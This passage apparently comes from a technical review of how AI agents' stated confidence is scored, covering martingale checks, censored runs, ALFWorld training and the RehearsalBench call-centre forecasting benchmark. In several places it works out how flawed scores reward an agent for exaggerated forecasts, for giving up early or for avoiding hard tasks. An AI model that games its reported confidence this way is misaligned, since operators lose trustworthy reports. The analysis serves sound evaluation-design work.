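$$E[q_{t+1} \mid h_t] = q_t.$$

Suppose the agent is about to run a test that passes half the time. The task's chance of success will be 0.7 if the test passes and 0.3 if it fails, so before the test it is the average of the two, 0.5. An agent that says 0.8 now but expects its next forecast to average 0.5 should already be saying 0.5. A sequence in which each forecast equals the agent's current expectation of the next one is called a martingale.

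In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) call a sequence of forecasts of one event calibrated if each forecast equals the chance of the event given all the forecasts up to that point. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale.

This is more demanding than calibration at each step. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it correctly forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on the easy ones and 0.2 on the hard ones. At the second step, it has lost the task description from its memory and forecasts 0.5 for every task. The forecasts are calibrated at each step, and the average revision is zero. But the revision is always −0.3 after a forecast of 0.8 and +0.3 after a forecast of 0.2, so anyone who saw the first forecast could have predicted it.

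An experimenter can look for such patterns without knowing any outcomes. Wilkinson and Ferro credit Nordhaus with observing that an efficient forecaster's revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a similar check to the reasoning of language models by regressing each change in belief on the belief before it. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the paper calls entrenchment. The forgetful agent above has a slope of −1. According to *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021), post-processing can correct the flaws that these checks reveal.

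The check works at a fixed step number but can fail at a fixed fraction of the run. Suppose half of all runs succeed after exactly three steps, the other half fail after nine, and nothing distinguishes them until the fourth step. An honest agent forecasts 0.5 at each of the first three steps, then 0 if it is still running. Two-thirds of the way through, a successful run is at step 2, with a forecast of 0.5, and a failing run is at step 6, with a forecast of 0. The average has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25 even though every forecast was honest, because the position of the checkpoint depends on when the run will end. The falling averages at 25%, 50% and 75% of the SWE-bench Pro runs therefore do not prove a predictable drift. To test for drift, an experimenter should record forecasts at fixed steps, such as 5, 10 and 20, and use the outcome, 0 or 1, for any run that has already ended.

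### What summaries of a run miss

Most evaluations reduce a run to one number and then score that number. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, take the last, average or lowest confidence in a run and calculate a trajectory ECE or trajectory Brier score from it. Which method has the lower ECE can depend on the summary used. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, one of their methods had a much lower ECE than another when they used the lowest confidence (0.138 against 0.210), but a slightly higher one when they used the average (0.221 against 0.215).

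The AUROC has the weakest requirements, since it depends only on whether successful runs get higher forecasts than failed runs. If a successful run has a forecast of 0.99 at every step and a failed run has 0.98 at every step, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although the average Brier score is 0.48.

Like ordinary ECE, trajectory ECE gives a perfect 0 to a constant forecast of the overall success rate, a weakness that Raghu and colleagues point out. If the summary is the last confidence, the score also ignores every earlier forecast, so an agent can say 0.99 until the final step, then give a calibrated forecast, and still get an ECE of 0.

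Pooling the forecasts from all steps doesn't solve this, because errors at different steps can cancel. Suppose an agent says 0.7 at the first step of 100 runs, of which 50 succeed, and 0.7 at the last step of 100 other runs, of which 90 succeed. In the pool, 140 of 200 runs succeed, which matches the forecast of 70%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a pooled ECE of this kind and warns that it can be small even when calibration fails at every stage.

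The Brier score of an averaged confidence can favour dishonest forecasts. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, the true chance is 0.5 at the first step and either 0.7 or 0.3 at the second, with equal probability. The average scores best in expectation when it equals the latest probability. If that probability is 0.7, honest forecasts average only 0.6, so an agent can improve its expected score by reporting 0.9 at the second step, which raises the average to 0.7.

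| | Honest | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second forecast | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Expected Brier score of the average | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at each step, equal weights | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Scoring the lowest confidence in the run has a similar fault. In the same example, an agent that starts every run with a forecast of 1 and then reports honestly has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an agent that is honest throughout gets a worse 0.23. Scoring the last confidence doesn't penalize honesty, but the earlier forecasts then have no effect on the score.

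### Runs cut off by a step limit

Many runs reach the benchmark's step limit before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded. Leaving them out biases the sample, because long runs tend to be difficult.

The exact correction replaces the missing outcome with the chance of success from the stopping point, $q_Z$, where $Z$ is the last observed step. Each forecast up to that point scores

$$q_Z\,\ell(f_t,1) + (1-q_Z)\,\ell(f_t,0).$$

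Suppose the limit had ended the three-step run above after two steps, and the agent would have succeeded in 40% of continuations. The forecast of 0.8 then scores 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.40, and the forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. With the original weights of 1/2 and 1/3, the total is 0.28. Raghu and colleagues prove that the honest sequence is again the only one with the best expected score, though this result covers only the forecasts made before the run stopped.

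The experimenter doesn't know $q_Z$ but can estimate it by restarting the agent from the saved state several times or by training a separate model. An easier option is to assume $q_Z = 0$ and count every cut-off run as a failure. In the example, this raises the score from 0.28 to 0.40.

Under this shortcut, an agent scores best by forecasting the chance that the run will succeed within the limit. If its chance of eventual success is 0.6, but a third of the successes would come after the limit, the best forecast is 0.4. Raghu and colleagues call the shortcut an approximation for this reason. But operators often want to know the lower figure. If the experimenter defines success as solving the task within 30 steps and tells the agent so, a run that reaches the limit has failed and needs no correction.

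The exact correction makes two assumptions. For a given task, the time of the cut-off must be unrelated to when the run would have ended by itself. Given the history up to the cut-off, the fact that the run was cut off must also give no further information about the outcome. A fixed step limit satisfies both assumptions, but a monitor that stops runs when they look bad violates the first, and Raghu and colleagues exclude such runs from their method.

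How much harm the monitor does depends on how the analyst handles the missing outcomes. Suppose an agent honestly forecasts a 0.5 chance of success at the start of each of 100 runs. After two steps, 50 runs have a 0.8 chance and the other 50 have a 0.2 chance. The monitor stops all the runs with a 0.2 chance. If the analyst drops the stopped runs, 80% of the rest succeed, and the best first forecast appears to be 0.8. If the analyst counts them as failures, it appears to be 0.4. If the analyst fills in their true chance of 0.2, it is 0.5 again. The exact correction still works here because the monitor had no information beyond what is in the history. If it also had the results of hidden tests, two runs with identical histories could have different chances of success, and the second assumption would fail too.

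*EarlyEval* (2026) stops runs in this way to make evaluation cheaper. A predictor monitors each run, and when its estimated probability of success or failure crosses a threshold, the system ends the run and records the predicted outcome. Scoring an agent's forecasts against those records would partly measure how well the agent agrees with the predictor.

### Results on four benchmarks

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on runs by one model, Gemma 4 31B, which stated its confidence at every step. They used HotpotQA, WebShop, the customer-service tasks of Tau2-Bench, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that the agent researches in a collection of Wikipedia texts. The table covers finished runs and uses front-loaded weights. "Rescaled" means after Platt scaling, with the curve for each half of the runs fitted on the other half. The constant forecast is the model's success rate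 on that benchmark.

| Benchmark (runs, success rate) | AUROC, raw / rescaled | Log score, raw / rescaled | Log score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (2,229, 84%) | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.569 / 0.425 | 0.436 |
| Tau2-Bench (201, 44%) | 0.62 / 0.61 | 6.351 / 0.679 | 0.687 |
| HotpotQA (1,529, 58%) | 0.56 / 0.54 | 2.642 / 0.677 | 0.679 |

On Tau2-Bench, rescaling improved the log score by 5.67 and barely changed the AUROC. Raghu and colleagues also rescaled the forecasts from the same runs with five different formulas that kept the ranking of the runs fixed, and the log scores again varied by 5.7. One of the formulas, $0.4 + 0.2f$, uses no outcomes. It turns a forecast of 1 into 0.6, which is enough to lower the log score to roughly 0.73.

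The size of the improvement depends heavily on where the researchers capped the probabilities. Most raw forecasts on Tau2-Bench were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, and the cap was 0.999999, so a forecast of 1.00 gets a penalty of 13.8 if the run fails. Since 56% of runs failed, roughly three-quarters or more of the forecasts in failing runs must have been at the cap to produce the raw average of 6.35. With a cap of 0.99, that average would have been about 2.4. The Brier score, which needs no cap, improved from 0.543 to 0.243, so the raw forecasts were very bad whatever the cap.

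Some of the models may not have been forecasting whether they would complete the task. The prompts for StrategyQA and HotpotQA define confidence as the probability that the agent will eventually solve the task correctly from the current state. Raghu and colleagues state that the definition is the same on all benchmarks, but the prompts they reproduce for Tau2-Bench and WebShop require only a number between 0 and 1 and a sentence explaining it. If a model writes 1.00 next to a request for a customer's order number, that could be its confidence in that step rather than in the outcome of the conversation.

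After rescaling, the forecasts beat a constant forecast by only 0.011 on StrategyQA, 0.008 on Tau2-Bench and 0.002 on HotpotQA. On Tau2-Bench, the fitted curves lowered forecasts of 0.90 to 0.33 and 1.00 to 0.47. The step-by-step score shows more clearly than an AUROC of 0.61 how little information the forecasts contained.

Besides the Brier and log scores, the paper reports an asymmetric score called Beta(2,4), and suggests scores of this type for cases where overconfidence would delay a call for help. However, under the paper's formula, the penalty is 1/60 for a failure after a forecast of 1 and 1/30 for a success after a forecast of 0, so Beta(2,4) penalizes extreme overconfidence less than extreme underconfidence.

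#### The cut-off runs

Of 500 runs on WebShop, 163 finished, 145 reached the limit of 30 steps, and 192 ended because the system could not read the agent's output. Raghu and colleagues left out the last group because malformed output probably means the agent was struggling. The finished runs took about ten steps on average, yet the model's stated confidence was almost the same in those runs as in the ones that reached the limit.

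The log score of the rescaled confidence was 0.816 on the finished runs and 0.657 once the cut-off runs counted as failures, an improvement of 0.159 (95% confidence interval 0.133 to 0.188). Raghu and colleagues present this as evidence that looking only at finished runs can change the conclusion about a forecaster.

The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a constant forecast improved by slightly more, 0.162. The constant forecast's published scores imply that 118 of the 163 finished runs succeeded (72%) and that the constant was 118/308, or 0.38. The rescaled confidence also averaged 0.38. Both apparently came from a fit that counted cut-off runs as failures, and they did badly on the finished runs because the success rate there was nearly twice as high. Always forecasting 0.5 would have done better on those runs, scoring 0.69. A constant based only on the finished runs would have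 been 0.72 and scored 0.59 on them, so the 0.67 that a constant of 0.38 scores on all 308 runs is worse.

Comparing the forecasters is more informative, but the differences are tiny. Stated confidence beat the constant forecast by 0.012 on the finished runs and by 0.009 on all 308 runs. With weights that halve at every step, its lead of 0.008 became a deficit of 0.0025.

One forecaster used the average probability of the tokens (word pieces) that the model wrote. Including the cut-off runs worsened its average score from 2.53 to 4.59. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since its average forecast was 0.70. But a failure after a forecast of 0.70 scores only 1.2, and the cut-off runs must have scored about 6.9 each to move the average that far. Probably about half of the forecasts were at the cap, which would suggest that the rescaling failed on one half of the runs.

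The test of the exact correction is more convincing. Raghu and colleagues took 100 HotpotQA runs that had reached the limit of seven steps and continued each up to ten times. In the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, the average chance of success was 0.24. About two-thirds of these runs never succeeded in any continuation, but 23% succeeded in more than half of them. The shortcut of counting cut-off runs as failures gave the rescaled confidence a log score of 0.469 (lower is better), while the exact correction gave 0.574, a difference of 0.105 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.148). For the raw confidence, the exact correction lowered the score from 1.925 to 1.287. The shortcut therefore makes forecasters with low probabilities look better, and confident ones look worse, than the exact correction does.

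The same pattern appeared when Raghu and colleagues cut finished runs short and hid 75% of the outcomes. The shortcut made the log score 0.675 worse on StrategyQA, where most runs succeed, and 0.056 better on HotpotQA. For Tau2-Bench, the paper's text gives an improvement of 0.161, but a table gives 0.303. The table is probably right, because dividing its figure by 0.75 gives the 0.404 reported elsewhere in the paper.

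### Weights that depend on the length of the run

The proof requires the experimenter to fix the weights in advance. In the experiments, however, $T$ is the length of each finished run, so nobody knows the weight of the first forecast until the run ends. If failing runs last longer than successful ones, the weight depends on the outcome.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why this matters, using a result by Gneiting and Ranjan. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best report is then the true probability of each outcome multiplied by its weight, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a step has weight $w_S$ in successful runs and $w_F$ in failing ones, the best forecast is

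$$f = \frac{q\,w_S}{q\,w_S + (1-q)\,w_F}.$$

In the earlier example, half the runs succeed after three steps and half fail after nine. The first forecast has a weight of 1/2 in a successful run and 1/5 in a failing one. The honest forecast is 0.5, but the report with the best expected score is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.10) = 0.71. At the second and third steps, the best reports are 0.65 and 0.52. The honest sequence has an expected Brier score of 0.192, while the exaggerated one has a better score of 0.170. Weighting all the steps in a run equally doesn't fix this if the weights still depend on the run's length. The first forecast then has a weight of 1/3 in a successful run and 1/9 in a failing one, and the best report is 0.75.

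Raghu and colleagues note that their theorem assumes a fixed length and say it should apply separately to the runs of each length. The guarantee still fails, because the agent doesn't know when it makes its forecast how long the run will be. In the example, anyone who knew the length would also know the outcome.

The effect could be considerable on WebShop. Suppose all 163 finished runs had taken ten steps. The first forecast would have a weight of 0.18 in those runs and 0.065 in the 145 that lasted 30 steps and counted as failures. A first forecast of 0.55 would then get the best score, although the true share of successes is 0.38. The score therefore rewards forecasts that start too high and come down later, a pattern that resembles confidence that only tracks the number of steps taken. A forecaster that gives the same probability at every step is unaffected, since each run's weights add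 up to 1. Platt scaling used the same weights, so the rescaled forecasts may also contain some of this distortion. The distortion is much too small to explain the gap of 5.67 on Tau2-Bench, but the rescaled forecasts' lead over the constant is only about 0.01 and could easily depend on it.

Calculating the weights from the step limit fixes this problem. With a limit of 30, the first forecast always has a weight of 2/31, the second a slightly smaller one, and steps after the end of a run add nothing. The proof then holds for runs of any length. However, short runs barely count, because a run that ends after three steps carries only 19% of the total weight. An agent could also improve its score by giving up early, so its success rate has to be reported alongside the score.

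## Whether step-by-step confidence shows foresight: household tasks in ALFWorld

An agent can seem good at forecasting its own failure just by recognizing hard tasks, or by lowering its confidence a little at every step, since long runs have usually gone wrong. Neither ability helps an operator judge whether a particular run is going wrong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP uses ALFWorld's simulated household tasks to separate these explanations. He then trains an agent on its forecasting errors to see which ability improves.

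In ALFWorld, an agent gets a task such as putting a clean mug on a desk, reads a description of what it can see, and picks a command from a list. The agent is told to write one command and, on the next line, its confidence from 0 to 100 that the run will succeed, so each number is a pre-action forecast. A run can last up to 30 steps. The agents are two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which succeeded in 20% and 37% of their runs on 128 test tasks.

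Hathidara compares every forecast with the outcome of the whole run rather than the correctness of the next command, because more than one command can be reasonable. For example, if a mug could be in any of several cupboards, it would be reasonable to open any of them. But every step of a run then gets the same label, so the task's difficulty and the run's length can affect the results.

### How difficulty and length raise the AUROC

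Take four invented tasks with five runs each, and one forecast per run:

| Task | Forecasts in successful runs | Forecasts in failed runs | AUROC within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.9 in all five | none | undefined |
| Easy | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Very hard | none | 0.1 in all five | undefined |

The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 91 of the 92 pairs from different tasks, but the forecasts do no better than chance on the eight pairs from the same task. Those eight count as four, so the pooled AUROC is (91 + 4)/100 = 0.95. The forecasts clearly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but they don't help identify the one run of the easy task that will fail.

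Real benchmarks can be even more lopsided. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed collections of repeated runs, many of them on coding tasks. More than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUROC came from different combinations of model and task. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Monitors that read the run itself scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks early in a run.

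Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed runs under fixed token budgets and found that stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The critic in Vasudev's experiment had an AUROC of 0.94, but that figure also pooled different tasks. Its within-task AUROC may have been lower, which could help explain why it did so much harm.

Comparing runs of the same task removes the effect of task difficulty but not of run length. Suppose one run succeeds after two steps and another fails after six, and in both the agent forecasts 0.6 at the first step and 0.1 less at each later one. The forecasts are identical at the two steps both runs reach, but comparing every step of the successful run with every step of the failed run still gives an AUROC of 0.83, because only the failed run has later steps with lower forecasts.

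The 7B agent's successful runs in ALFWorld were much shorter than its failed ones. They made up 20% of its runs but only 5.7% of its steps, so they took about seven steps on average if every failed run used all 30. An agent whose confidence simply falls throughout a run, as Claude's did in nearly all its coding runs, would do well on a pooled measure here. Confidence should be low at step 28 of 30, so the fall is reasonable, but an operator could get the same information by counting steps.

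### What the untrained agents could foresee

Hathidara uses four versions of the AUROC, which differ in the steps they compare:

| Measure | Comparison | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one | Difficulty, length, foresight about the run |
| Between tasks | The same, after replacing each forecast with the average for its task | Mainly difficulty |
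| Within a task | Steps from successful and failed runs of one task | Length, foresight about the run |
| Matched by depth | Steps with the same number in runs of one task | Foresight about the run |

To calculate the depth-matched measure, let $a_{s,t}$ be the AUROC of the forecasts made at step $t$ in the runs of task $s$. The measure is the average

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(s,t)\in C} a_{s,t},$$

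where $C$ contains every combination of task and step that includes both a run that will succeed and one that will fail. The within-task measure is a similar average over tasks. Hathidara calculates the measures over all steps, over the first three, or at the first step only, where length can't play any part. As a baseline, he replaces each forecast with minus the step number, so that earlier steps always rank higher.

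These are the AUROCs for the untrained agents, with some of the 95% intervals:

| Measure | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.698 |
| Pooled, all steps, step number only | 0.817 | 0.755 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Within a task, all steps | 0.651 (0.598 to 0.704) | 0.653 (0.599 to 0.707) |
| Within a task, all steps, step number only | 0.750 | 0.683 |
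| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 (0.515 to 0.696) | 0.456 (0.395 to 0.519) |
| Within a task, first step | 0.529 (0.432 to 0.620) | 0.400 (0.309 to 0.493) |
| Matched by depth, all steps | 0.633 (0.565 to 0.715) | 0.616 (0.572 to 0.667) |

Within tasks, the step number is a better predictor than the agent's own confidence for both models, though only narrowly for the 14B model. But the depth-matched results are above chance, so the agents have some foresight about individual runs. They are better at recognizing hard tasks, although the 7B agent can do this only after some feedback. In a check on 64 tasks with random sampling turned off, its first-step confidence was 50% on every task.

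An agent can have a low within-task AUROC at the start even if it is good at predicting its own success. All runs of a task begin in the same situation, so they have the same chance of success before the first action. Accurate forecasts would therefore be the same for every run, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Good forecasts can differ much only later, when one run has found the mug and another hasn't. An experimenter could estimate the best achievable AUROC by restarting runs many times from saved states, but Hathidara didn't do this.

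Early confidence also predicted correctness poorly in the search tasks of Li and colleagues, although their models were larger (27 billion to a trillion parameters) and their AUROC pooled different questions. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before an agent's last change of search direction, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the next five. The pattern was the same when they analysed questions of similar difficulty separately.

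### Training an agent on its forecasting errors

Hathidara trained the 7B agent with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several runs of the same task. Each of the 120 rounds of training works like this:

1. The agent attempts each of four tasks six times, with a forecast at every step. The training tasks are ones on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
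2. Each run ends in success ($Y=1$) or failure ($Y=0$), and all its steps get that label.
3. A step with forecast $c$ earns $1-(c-Y)^2$, which is 1 minus the Brier score. It also earns 0.2 for correct formatting and, in one version, a "spread" bonus of $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$ that discourages forecasts near 0 and 1.
4. The training program calculates how far the run's outcome and the step's reward are above or below the average for the six runs, and adds the two differences.
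5. It adjusts the model to make responses with a positive total more likely and responses with a negative total less likely.

The agent also gains from success, so the reward resembles a point for success minus the Brier score, a reward that gives an agent no reason to fail on purpose.

However, the spread bonus makes the reward slightly improper. If the true chance of success is $p$, a forecast of $(p+0.2)/1.4$ maximizes the expected reward, so the best forecast for an agent facing certain failure is 0.14. With a success rate of 5.7% across steps, such forecasts would average 0.18. The trained agent averaged 0.16, so the bonus probably explains most of its remaining overconfidence. Another version replaces this bonus with one for forecasts far from the group's average ("dispersion" in the table below), and two more give successes and failures equal total weight.

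The table shows how much the AUROC changed, with 95% intervals. The control agent had the same training without any reward for accurate forecasts.

| Measure | Control | Brier with spread | Brier with dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | +0.019 (−0.010 to 0.051) | +0.072 (0.026 to 0.112) | +0.101 (0.069 to 0.134) |
| Between tasks, first three steps | +0.033 (−0.004 to 0.082) | +0.037 (−0.017 to 0.085) | +0.072 (0.029 to 0.115) |
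| Within a task, first three steps | −0.054 (−0.118 to 0.018) | −0.059 (−0.184 to 0.059) | −0.092 (−0.262 to 0.062) |
| Matched by depth, all steps | +0.013 (−0.080 to 0.133) | +0.027 (−0.059 to 0.124) | +0.035 (−0.060 to 0.140) |

Before the experiment, Hathidara chose the within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test. None of the four versions passed it. The evidence is thin either way, because the comparison can use only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before training and again after it. For the dispersion version, the average over all eligible tasks rose from 0.606 to 0.661, but it fell on the seven tasks that were eligible both times.

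The first forecast did improve. Pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed near chance. Hathidara concludes that the agent learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. The untrained agent could already do this fairly well by the third step, so the practical gain seems small. If an operator let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, its success rate would be 36.2% without the training and between 34.9% and 36.2% with it. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, though, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

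Calibration seems to have improved much more, though as Hathidara acknowledges, much of the improvement came from learning how rarely steps belong to successful runs. Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Always forecasting each agent's own step-level success rate would also have given Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. In the first three steps, the trained agents did somewhat better than a constant forecast, with Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157 against 0.151 to 0.162.

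In a separate experiment on recorded runs, training raised the pooled AUROC from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in the text game TextWorld, and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, respectively. Hathidara couldn't calculate within-task results because each task had only one recorded run.

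Live training in TextWorld did raise the within-task AUROC, by 0.265 at the first step (interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps (0.010 to 0.130). Hathidara couldn't establish the cause of this gain, and the gain is weak evidence of foresight because the within-task AUROC over the first three steps was close to 0.5 for every agent, trained or not. For the 14B model in ALFWorld, the pooled AUROC rose by 0.032, but the interval includes zero (−0.016 to 0.073).

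### Training on surprising results

Hathidara rewards the forecast directly. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead use the forecast to decide which answers count most in training. After the model answers, but before it is given the result, a second prompt has it label its answer "correct", "wrong" or "uncertain". This label is a post-action forecast. If the model labels a wrong answer "correct" or a correct answer "wrong", the training program multiplies the usual update for that answer by $1+\alpha$. All other answers keep a weight of 1. The model gets no reward for the self-assessment itself.

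On science questions with $\alpha=0.5$, the share of failures among answers the model had called correct fell from 76.8% to 20.9% during training, while its success rate rose from 22.9% to 73.2%. If the model had called every answer correct, the share would have fallen from 77.1% to 26.8%, so better answers alone could account for about 50 points of the 56-point drop.

The comparison with other ways of weighting is more informative. These are the results at the end of training on the science questions, with $\alpha=1$ wherever some answers got extra weight:

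| Answers given extra weight | Failures among answers called correct | Wrong self-assessments among all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 35.2% |
| A random selection | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Wrong self-assessments | 23.9% | 21.1% |

Giving extra weight to every failure, which requires no forecast, did almost as well on overconfidence as giving it only to wrong self-assessments. Zhang and colleagues compare the 25.0% from weighting every failure with the 20.9% from their method at $\alpha=0.5$, which makes their method's advantage look larger than it is at equal weights. The forecast seems to have helped more on a set of tool-use tasks, where overconfidence was 39.3% with weighting all failures and 33.6% with weighting wrong self-assessments.

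Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent that holds conversations about mathematics homework. With ordinary reinforcement learning and $\alpha=2$, failures among the responses it called good fell to 2.5%, the lowest figure for that kind of training. But the agent had begun to predict failure almost every time, which left it few chances to be overconfident. Interpreting the 2.5% therefore also requires the overall accuracy of its self-assessments, which was 84.0%, barely above the 83.5% without the method.

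### Whether trained forecasts can still test calibration

A Brier score from new runs still measures forecast accuracy after training, as long as the agent can't improve it by changing the outcome. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to look calibrated by avoiding difficult but necessary tasks. There was little sign of this in ALFWorld, where the trained agents succeeded in 18.9% to 20.3% of runs, compared with 20.1% before training. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026), however, reports that a fixed reward for calibration reduced task accuracy, and proposes varying the reward's weight during training.

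In the homework experiment, the judge that decided whether a response was good used the same 7B model as the agent, although it could also see the user's next message. The two may make the same mistakes, so better agreement between them doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts. The science results were graded against an independent answer key, but they come from the first and last five training steps. Zhang and colleagues list testing the self-assessments on held-out questions as future work.

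Hathidara used separate test tasks, but they came from the same environment as the training tasks and had the same step limit. An agent that had only learned that it usually fails in this environment would still look well calibrated on them. Cutting the limit from 30 steps to 10 would be a harder test. Success would become less likely, and an agent that judges its own chances should lower its forecasts before seeing any results under the new limit.

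## Forecasting the effects of company changes: RehearsalBench

The agents in the coding, search and household tasks forecast whether a run would succeed. A manager who asks a model whether to install an AI voice agent in a call centre needs a forecast of how much it would change waiting times, repeat calls and costs compared with not installing it. The manager can never fully check this forecast, because the company sees what happens with the voice agent or without it, but not both. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated call centres, where the same weeks can be run both with and without the voice agent.

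RehearsalBench tested ten models on the contact centres of 14 fictional banks, with two runs per model at each bank. Nine models completed enough runs to be ranked. All nine beat a forecast of no effect, by 53% to 77%, and on average they got the direction of every effect right. However, they greatly exaggerated some effects, and part of their lead comes from the no-effect forecast being easy to beat.

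### How the simulated banks work

The simulator models a queue of calls. Each call has an arrival time, a type, a handling time and a maximum time the caller will wait. Callers who would have to wait longer than that hang up, and some of them call again. Some callers who get through also call back later, which counts as a repeat contact.

Siddiqui and Perera estimated these quantities from the January to June 1999 records of a real, anonymous bank (Bank A). When they gave the simulator the actual arrival times and staff numbers for later months, it reproduced the overall results in the records. It did the same for the consumer-loan line of a second bank (Bank B) from 2001 to 2003. All 14 test banks are variations on Bank A. For example, callers are up to 2.4 times as patient, and weekly calls range from 4,700 to 17,300.

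### Choosing a plan, then forecasting the same changes

In phase 1, the model acts as the centre's manager. It reads 26 weeks of management reports, the staff roster, a cost sheet and statements from stakeholders such as the finance department. It can also pay for evidence, including a pilot, which is a simulated trial of one intervention on about a third of the staff or calls. A pilot costs $15,000 for every two weeks and gives a noisy result. The model then chooses a plan, which can combine several interventions or keep current operations, and forecasts the results. The experimenters lock the plan and forecasts.

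At one bank, the finance team wanted to cut payroll by 10%. GPT-6 Astra found that 15,957 weekday calls had come in between 21:00 and midnight, when nobody was on duty. It moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peaks, but declined to promise the payroll cut. It forecast that 11.0% of callers would hang up, with an 80% interval of 9.8% to 12.4%, and the simulated figure was 10.6%.

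This was a good forecast, but it is hard to compare with other models' forecasts because those models would have chosen other plans. A model that forecasts the results of only its own plan can also do well by choosing a plan with predictable results. CEO-Bench, in which each agent forecasts the cash of the company it runs, has the same limitation.

Phase 2 therefore starts a fresh conversation and gives every model the same list of interventions. Six of them apply at every bank:

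- cutting about two members of staff
- installing an AI voice agent that resolves some calls by itself
- offering a callback to anyone whose expected wait is over five minutes
- giving all staff an AI assistant
- adding online self-service for the largest simple type of call
- coaching each member of staff for two hours a month

Some banks have one or two further changes to the roster or to the way calls reach staff. For each intervention, the model forecasts the effect on five outcomes: the share of callers who hang up, the average wait, the average handling time, the share of repeat contacts, and the staff cost. Each bank has 30 to 40 effects in total, and the model gives a point estimate and an 80% interval for each. The simulator carries out the interventions, so the model can't make their effects easier to predict.

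### Replaying the same calls

For each bank, the experimenters generated 200 call sequences of 13 weeks each. A sequence fixes when the calls arrive, how long they take and how patient the callers are. The simulator runs every sequence once with current operations and once with the intervention, and the difference between the two results is the intervention's effect for that sequence. The experimenters can therefore look up the counterfactual in the simulator.

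Using the same calls also removes most of the noise. Suppose the share of callers who hang up has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across sequences, because some quarters are busier. If the experimenter tested an intervention on one random sequence and current operations on another, the difference between the two shares would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which could easily hide an effect of half a point. When both are tested on the same calls, a busy quarter raises both shares. If the correlation between the shares is 0.95, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.6 points, and the experimenter needs only a twentieth as many sequences for the same precision.

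The comparison is less clean in *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which AI players run civilizations. Li, Yu and colleagues edit a saved game, for example by changing a civilization's treasury, then continue it with and without the edit. But an edit can change how the game uses its random numbers, so the two continuations also differ by luck. They estimate that even a forecaster who knew everything in the saved game would score only 0.39 on a measure of effect size where 1 is perfect.

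### The interval score

An interval forecast can fail by missing the outcome or by being too wide to be useful. Coverage detects only the first fault. As *QuantSightBench* (2026) points out, a model that always forecasts a range from minus infinity to infinity has perfect coverage. The interval score penalizes both faults. If the interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and the true effect is $y$, the score for an 80% interval is

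$$(u-l) + 10\,\max(l-y,\,0) + 10\,\max(y-u,\,0).$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the width of the interval, and the other two penalize outcomes below or above the interval in proportion to their distance from it. The factor of 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the share of outcomes that an 80% interval may miss.

Suppose a model forecasts that a voice agent will raise repeat contacts by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and the true effect is 0.10. The interval is 0.4 wide and misses by 0.2, so it scores 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.4. A guess of zero has no width and misses by 0.10, so it scores 1.0. An interval from 0 to 1 contains the true effect but is 1.0 wide, so it also scores 1.0.

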